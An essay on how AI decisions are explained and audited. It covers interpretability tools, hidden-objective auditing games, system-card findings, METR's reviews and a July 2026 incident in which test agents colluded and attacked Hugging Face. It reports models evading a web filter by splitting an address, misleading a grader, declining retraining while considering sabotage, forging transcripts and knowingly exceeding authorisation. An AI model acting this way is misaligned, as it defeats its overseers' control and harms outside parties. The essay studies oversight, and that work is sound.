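Many explanations of AI decisions are made without looking inside the model. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a popular method of this kind, in 2016. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, LIME runs the model on thousands of slightly altered versions of her application and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The formula might show that each extra €1,000 of income adds two points to her score and each missed payment takes away 30.

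She can understand this, and an expert can repeat the exercise. But the formula describes how the model's answers vary for applications similar to hers, which is different from how the model reached its answer. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this difference in 2020. They built a model that decided by race when given real people's records and by harmless details when given the artificial records that such methods generate, so the explanations looked innocent.

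Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes cases and use simple ones instead. Any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it in every respect would be the model itself. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten. Her alternative to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, and defendants can check the result themselves.

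Nobody knows how to build a model this simple that can rewrite payments software. But an organisation can often use complicated agents to make something simple. The bank's agents wrote ordinary code, and an engineer can read the faulty part without understanding the agents. Similarly, a lender could have agents draft a one-page lending rule, then apply that rule instead of asking a language model to judge each applicant. The lender could then explain every refusal, though it might struggle to explain why the agents proposed that rule.

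### Probes and features

The simplest way to look inside a model is with a probe, a formula that detects one property in the model's activations. Researchers might record activations from 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 dishonest ones, then find the formula's weights that best separate the two groups. If each activation had only two numbers, the formula might be twice the first minus three times the second, and any score above 1 would count as dishonest. An answer whose numbers were 1.5 and 0.2 would score 2.4, so the probe would flag it.

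Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same and takes little compute. Anthropic (2026) reports in its system card for Mythos 5 that it ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert" to probes, which he finds boring but effective.

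Probes are good at flagging problems but poor at explaining them, because a probe may respond to anything that tends to accompany the property it is meant to detect. For example, an Anthropic probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding agent that had found the finished solution in a project's history and used it. That result would not justify telling a regulator that the agent cheated because it was bored.

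Probes also find only what researchers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a model's concepts without a list drawn up in advance. A model seems to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary that it learns. Take the activation (2, 3, 2) and a dictionary that includes (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The network can rebuild the activation from two of these entries:

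$$2 \times (1,0,1) + 3 \times (0,1,0) = (2,3,2).$$

A person or another model then reads the passages where each feature is most active and names the feature. If the first feature is strongest in passages about interest rates and the second in passages about deadlines, the activation probably combines those ideas. But training rewards the network only for rebuilding activations from few features. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the features need not make sense to people, and that a name may describe only something that usually accompanies the feature.

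Sparse autoencoders have given disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in types of request that had not appeared in training, and simple probes did better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) likewise found no consistent advantage over simple methods. Anthropic tried to use sparse autoencoders to measure how often Mythos 5 was thinking about a grader, and failed. It suspects that the autoencoder lacked the right features or that the procedure for naming them was inadequate. Anthropic is still working on the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a new version that works on whole turns of a conversation.

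### Tracing an answer

A list of active features does not show which of them produced the answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show this. To make the graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a replacement model that imitates the original but is built from features people can inspect. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, discarded the weak connections, and grouped related features.

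For example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". They would have had no reason to expect that answer if the explanation had been wrong.

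No current method does better than this on truth and openness to challenge. The same researchers also found that when the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schools teach, so an investigator who relied on its account would have been misled.

A bigger problem is that the graphs are incomplete. They gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only part of the calculation. A graph also describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answers in a different way from the original. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing features in the original reduces that worry, but it does not remove it. Each graph covers the choice of only one token, and people can spend hours interpreting the graph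 for a short prompt, whereas the faulty payments code might contain several hundred tokens and depend on a very long transcript.

### Translating activations into English

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that explains a model's activations in text anyone can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbaliser, learns to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The second, the reconstructor, learns to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

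The usual measure of success is the share of variation that survives the round trip:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. Anthropic's versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the translation of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the translation, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

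A second case is closer to what an investigator would face. A user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. The translations also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to mislead.

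In the most useful case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, so the researchers examined the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. That explanation would be very useful to a regulator, because anyone with access can inspect the data and the developer can correct it.

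The translations are much less dependable. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, when Anthropic compared the Opus 4.6 translations with the text the model had been reading, 64% of statements about the general theme were correct, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. In the carrot example, the translation quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Investigators can check such statements against the transcript, but they have no similar way to check a statement that the model intended to deceive someone.

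Šekrst and Geld think this problem comes from how training scores a translation. Suppose an activation is typical of words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the translation adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class might barely change the score. A translation can therefore be good enough to identify an activation but wrong about what the activation does.

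*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested something close to this on a small model. Training normally begins with another model's guesses about what an activation might contain, and the experimenters replaced these with deliberately false ones. The finished system scored 0.68 for reconstruction, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough for reconstruction and makes the comparison less damning. Only 7.6% of the ordinary version's statements were judged plausible. Still, the result shows that a good reconstruction score is little evidence that the translation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment by Slava Chalnev, in which descriptions picked out the right activation from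 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to show that the system worked as designed, but not that the descriptions were good.

Researchers are trying to fix this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training makes translations more useful for predicting what a model will do but also adds unsupported details. They proposed a different training signal that limits these additions. The method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) outperformed the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of a text and by up to 9.3 points at recovering details.

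The most important question after a failure is what caused it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied this question in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave a small model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark to find out whether the mark was responsible. They then tested whether a judge who saw only the text translation of the model's activations could tell if the mark had caused the error. Their improvements to the translation method helped with most other tasks but not with this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in different circumstances.

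If so, to find out what caused a decision, an investigator should often change the circumstances and run the model again. The supplier in the payments case could restart the agent just before it wrote the faulty lines, 100 times with the original clause and 100 times with a clearer one. If the fault nearly disappeared with the clearer clause, the original wording probably caused it. The supplier can run this test without interpreting the activations, but only if it has kept the old model.

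### Looking for a planted objective

A good way to test these methods is to hide something in a model and see whether investigators can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted would score highly with the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They trained it partly on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model to conceal its objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

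The three teams that found the objective had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only talk to the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on samples of the training data. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, but partly to find the documents that revealed the objective. An auditor of a real model may have no such documents to find, because an unwanted objective could arise without anyone writing it down.

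Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with AI auditors and withheld the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the translation method found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. This is an advance, since the translations sometimes mentioned reward-model biases or even the fictional study. But most attempts still failed, and translations from a later layer of the model did not reveal the overall objective. If each attempt succeeded independently 13% of the time, 20 attempts would include at least one success about 94% of the time, but in a real audit nobody would have an answer key to show which of the 20 reports was right.

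Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI investigator examined each model and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat window. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. The tool had another AI system write many different openings for the model to continue, and collected the model's continuations.

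Tools that examine a model's internals helped in some cases. For one model that had learned to criticise AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because the investigator could use features about regulation to decide what to ask. But on the models that researchers had trained most thoroughly to conceal their planted behaviours, these tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. It sometimes followed false leads or failed to see what the evidence meant. The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop by accident, so the overall success rates could be too optimistic.

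### What system cards have reported

Developers now use these methods on their own models before release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview includes a section on features for "transgressive action". The model had once used macros, a kind of programming shortcut, despite an instruction not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The translations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader.

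In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that it represented those actions internally as transgressive while taking them. In one test, its instructions prohibited direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The translations described this as a deliberate trick to get around the filter.

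The translations added little in this case, because nobody splits up a web address like that by accident. They were more useful when the model described an image it had never received. A reader could not tell from the description alone whether the model was confused or making it up, but the translations repeatedly described the content as fabricated.

A tribunal's decision to punish someone can depend on whether they broke a rule knowingly or by mistake. The same distinction in a model affects whether clearer instructions are likely to be enough, as in the exercises where Astra attacked outside targets.

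Anthropic does not treat the translations as reliable readings of the model's thoughts. They show which ideas the model associates with its situation, but not whether it is acting on them. In another test, an investigator asked the model whether it would agree to retraining that limited its autonomy. It calmly declined and promised not to sabotage anything, while the translations included the phrase "weighing sabotage". The model may have considered sabotage, or the translator may have picked up the theme of a conversation that was largely about resistance. Anthropic also instructed the AI system searching the transcripts to look for conflicts between the model's words and its activations, mostly in transcripts it already considered worrying, so the examples show that such conflicts occur, but not how often.

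The strongest evidence in the card comes from an experiment on the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Anthropic compared pairs of prompts, one of which mentioned grading, to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to being graded. It then weakened that direction in some coding tasks. The model became less likely to praise its own conduct, present minor choices as matters of judgement or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward fell, but the substance of its code hardly changed. The experiment used a different version of the model, so the final one may behave differently. Other researchers could repeat the experiment if they had access to the model.

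### Can it rule out deception?

In a 2025 essay, Amodei argued that people cannot set firm limits on the behaviour of systems they do not understand, and that this keeps AI out of many high-stakes uses. The second point has become less true since then, as the use of Claude in Maven shows. Many researchers hoped interpretability would solve the problem, since a deceptive model can control its output but faking its internal calculations would be much harder.

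In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejects his earlier view that interpretability could reliably detect deception. He thinks supporters of that view are right to distrust tests of behaviour but do not hold interpretability to the same standard. Every current tool introduces errors, and a failure to find deception may mean only that researchers missed it. Nobody knows how much of a model researchers must understand to be confident that it is not deceptive, and even 99% might not be enough.

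One commenter replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another pointed out that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers have studied. Nanda added that the supposedly understood part might still contain hidden information, for instance in the exact strength of each feature. The proposal seems sound in principle but far from practical.

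The auditing game suggests how little a clean result means. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an auditor would find such an objective 13% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is still about 8.8%. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have read about machines that reveal a model's "thoughts" will treat the absence of a suspicious translation as proof that nothing is wrong.

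Nanda still considers interpretability worthwhile because it can catch things that other methods miss. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explained that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now worked on narrower problems where it could measure success. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Anthropic's work since then has produced better tools for raising suspicions about a model, but it has not shown that Nanda is wrong to doubt that interpretability can rule out deception.

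### A perfect translation

Even if all these technical problems were solved and someone could translate every step inside a model into accurate English, the bank's regulator would still face several difficulties.

The most obvious problem is volume. If the agents produced ten million tokens, their model had 100 layers and each activation took 100 words to translate, the full account would be 100 billion words long. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 3,700 working years to read it. An engineer who already knew which lines were wrong would have much less to read. If those lines came to 400 tokens and she read the translation of a single layer, she would finish in under three hours. She might then have to trace the mistake back to something another agent wrote weeks earlier, but she could do that one step at a time.

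A perfect translation would therefore help much more with explaining a known failure than with preventing one that nobody has foreseen. An overseer who has to approve the software before anything goes wrong does not know where to look. She could ask another model to summarise the 100 billion words, but she would have to trust it not to leave out anything important.

Some steps might also involve concepts that people lack. A translator could define such a concept accurately, but the definition might run to thousands of conditions, and a reader could understand each one without seeing what they had in common. People can learn some new concepts from examples instead. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on similar positions. But they were among the best players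 in the world, and the researchers had selected ideas that another program could learn from examples. The result may not extend to the bank's engineer, who would be learning about settlement rules while a regulator waited.

Even if she understood everything, someone would have to decide whether the agent's conduct was acceptable. If the crucial passage read, "The contract is ambiguous. The simpler reading passes all the tests, so use that," some programmers would consider this reasonable and others would say the agent should have asked. The answer depends on what the bank's customers were entitled to expect, so the translation can't settle it. It also wouldn't show whether the bank was right to use agents or did enough checking, because the evidence for that is in the bank's own decisions.

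### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or ranks job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems that help to run critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It may have little practical effect before December 2027 because it depends on the high-risk category, whose main rules the EU has postponed.

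The article does not mention activations or require anyone to describe the model's internal steps. A related ruling suggests how courts may read it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure actually used and of how her personal data had figured in it. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The court added that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

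A lender could often provide that by running its model again with altered data, much as LIME does. The lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with €3,000 more income. She could understand and challenge this explanation, and it would be true of her case as long as the model gave consistent answers. This works less well when a language model has read a ten-page application and written an assessment of it. The application isn't a short list of numbers to vary, and the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that shaped its assessment.

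Interpretability could serve as a check there. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested language models on realistic hiring decisions and found that the rates at which they recommended candidates for interview differed by up to 12% between otherwise similar candidates of different races or sexes. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. When the researchers removed the directions in the activations that represented race and sex, the differences usually fell below 1%. A rejected candidate would learn more from the result of such a test than from a general statement that other applicants were strong. But Article 86 places the duty to explain on the employer, which usually rents its model and cannot see the activations. An employer that wanted to offer this evidence would need an agreement with its supplier in place before any candidate asked for an explanation.

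## Audits: what outside examination can establish without following every step

An audit is an examination of a system, its records or its makers against a stated standard, by someone who does not run the system. Accountants audit large companies without following every transaction. They test a sample, look at how the company controls the rest, and give an opinion that investors use. AI auditors might be able to do something similar for work that no person can follow. For example, an employer that rents a model to screen job candidates cannot see the model's activations, and neither can the candidates who are rejected. Both could rely on an outside auditor to whom the supplier gives access.

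### What an auditor examines

In the payments case, a process audit could start with the company that supplied the model. The auditor would ask who there can block a release, then read the records of recent releases to see whether anyone had done so. A model audit tests the model, perhaps by giving it 500 contracts to interpret and counting its mistakes. An audit of a deployed use examines what one organisation does with a model, so the auditor would look at the bank's tests, the permissions it gave its agents and the engineer's approval. An incident audit would begin with the missing money and work backwards.

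A good result in one kind of audit is weak evidence of a good result in another. A model might interpret 99% of contracts correctly and still produce faulty software at a bank that lets agents write their own tests.

Developers also use agents in their own work, sometimes built on models they never release. An auditor who tested only products on sale would miss these agents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents working inside their companies.

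### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, distinguishes several levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine all of the model's internal numbers and retrain it. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

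Suppose a model refuses 1,000 requests for help with making a poison. An auditor with black-box access cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse, but an auditor with white-box access can train the refusals away and ask again. She can do this without taking a copy of the model, either at the developer's office or through a system that runs her tests.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

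The most detailed proposal for grading audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), has four levels of assurance. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
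| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of |

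In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best that existing audits had achieved. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and did not think the two highest levels were feasible yet. Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

At level 1 the auditor relies largely on what the company tells her. She may not know whether customers use the same model she tested. Auditors at level 2 would check this. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to lapse when the facts behind it change. For a company that replaces its model every few months, a yearly audit would be out of date most of the time.

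### Records an auditor can trust

Most audits depend on records, and an agent's own account of its work is a poor record. If one of the bank's agents reports that it tested 500 contracts, the auditor should check the testing tool's log, which shows how many tests ran. She should prefer records that the agent could not have changed.

She also needs to know that nobody has altered the records since. One method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from text. Changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry can include the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone edits entry 200, it will no longer match the fingerprint in entry 201. A forger could recalculate every later fingerprint, but if the bank sends the latest one to its regulator each evening, the forged log won't match the regulator's copy. This method can reveal later edits, but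 not an entry that was false from the start or an event that the software never logged.

An auditor can compare records from two different systems to find missing events. If the bank's message server delivered 40,000 messages but the agents' transcripts show them sending only 31,000, some of the transcripts are incomplete.

The EU's AI Act requires less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, spot substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates. The article lists specific contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must include the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and deployers have the same duty.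 Neither article requires logs to cover a model's reasoning or to be protected against tampering. The EU has postponed the duties in both articles until at least December 2027.

Article 73 may be more useful to investigators. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise the provider could replace a faulty model before anyone could test it.

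### Reading 30,000 runs

Even perfect records are of little use if nobody reads them. Suppose one in 10,000 agent runs contains a serious fault. By the same arithmetic as for a system's track record, an auditor who picks runs at random must read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. At ten minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

She also has to recognise the fault when she sees it. If she misses half of such faults, she needs 60,000 runs. If she caught only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, she would need about 220,000 runs and 20 working years.

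Random sampling works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If one run in 50 contains a fault, an auditor needs to sample only 149 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run, and she could read them in about 25 hours. She can also concentrate on risky runs, such as those in which an agent moved money or deleted data. She will find more faults this way if she has guessed correctly where they are, but she can't use that sample to estimate how common faults are overall.

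An AI reviewer can read every run. Suppose 100 of a million runs contain a serious fault, and the reviewer catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound runs. It will flag about 10,000 runs, which a person can check in roughly 1,700 hours. She would find 90 faults, whereas reading 30,000 randomly chosen runs would turn up three on average.

But her conclusion now depends on the reviewer, so she needs to know how many faults it misses. Ten faults remain among about 990,000 unflagged runs. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, she would have to read about 256,000 of those runs, more than eight times the original sample. Testing the reviewer on planted faults takes far less work, but it only measures how well the reviewer finds faults like the planted ones.

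### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which agents try to break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately. Many were given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and found a place to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

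OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

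The investigators agreed to help explain the agents' conduct by answering seven questions about it. They had no mandate to judge OpenAI's conduct, and they did not examine whether its safeguards had been adequate, how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned remedies would work. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, each from a single agent's run. Many were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person would need about 100 hours to read one and more than 70 working years to read them all.

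The investigators instead had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts. They ran 12 searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents without a clear benefit to the agent's own task. The model explained the context of each relevant passage and rated the passage's importance from one to five. Additional agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, followed up in the full transcripts and wrote reports. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

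The chains of thought were most valuable for establishing why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they were looking for information about the grader, although OpenAI had never switched on such a check. MINT Research, which summarises the investigation, reports that the analysis agents attributed this motive to 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. From the agents' actions alone, an investigator might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to their tests, which they already had a way to produce.

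The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions, so clearer instructions would probably not have been enough to prevent a repeat. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

### What the investigators could not be sure of

The first transcripts OpenAI supplied gave a very incomplete picture. By the end of the second visit, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six with a more thorough search.

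OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and the investigators repeated the test. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The test worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records. Any auditor who receives a company's selection of evidence should try a similar test.

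Some transcripts were also false in places, because agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear examples. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting an earlier part of its transcript, but they could not rule this out, because a good enough forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. Records the agents did not control are more reliable. Hugging Face, for instance, reconstructed part of the attack from more than 17,000 actions.

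The investigators did not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and they could not interpret some of the agents' phrases. They were also less sure of their conclusions because they had relied heavily on AI. Their analysis agents produced more than 1,000 pages, which were often hard to understand and tended to bury the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent in the incident disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic, the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

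Wijk and colleagues noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol. The investigators did not catch Sol lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but no person had that much time.

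In an AI-assisted essay on the incident, Rao describes how such errors can build up. An agent produces a story about its situation, an AI analyst summarises the story, and investigators base a report on the summary. The analyst and the investigators may each treat an interpretation from the previous step as fact. The risk varies by finding. Anyone with the data can count the messages with a simple program, but the figure for the agents' motives depends on how Sol interpreted their reasoning. The finding that OpenAI never ran the feared check depends on neither the message count nor Sol's interpretation.

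Future investigators may have less usable evidence, because models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, said in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) that an investigator might one day find only "numbers everywhere".

Some of the most important questions about the incident can be answered without reading a transcript. MINT Research reports that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running during these tests, and somebody at OpenAI can explain why. OpenAI says the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Reading a random sample of runs might also have revealed that agents were using the message board. Even if OpenAI had launched 60,000 agents, one in 50 would have used the board, so a random sample of 150 finished runs would very probably have included one of them.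 The agents' reactions were also easy to notice, as when one wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the others.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An auditor can also examine a company's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It claimed that the models probably could not do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the harms a misaligned model might attempt.

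In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

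METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because models' capabilities are growing quickly. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and assessed Anthropic's evidence without gathering their own. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

Anthropic has since adopted better terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

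Evaluators may be unable to publish key evidence even when they have much deeper access, as in METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. In a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

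The deeper access let METR see more evidence, but readers could check less of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That would at least let a forum with some power over the company see the evidence.

### Do audits change what companies do?

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied law on AI audits. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to change a tool with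 a low one.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students examine 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, since employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results chose not to publish. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditing experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because it did not clearly define who counts as an independent auditor.

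Enforcement was also weak. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to their December 2025 report.

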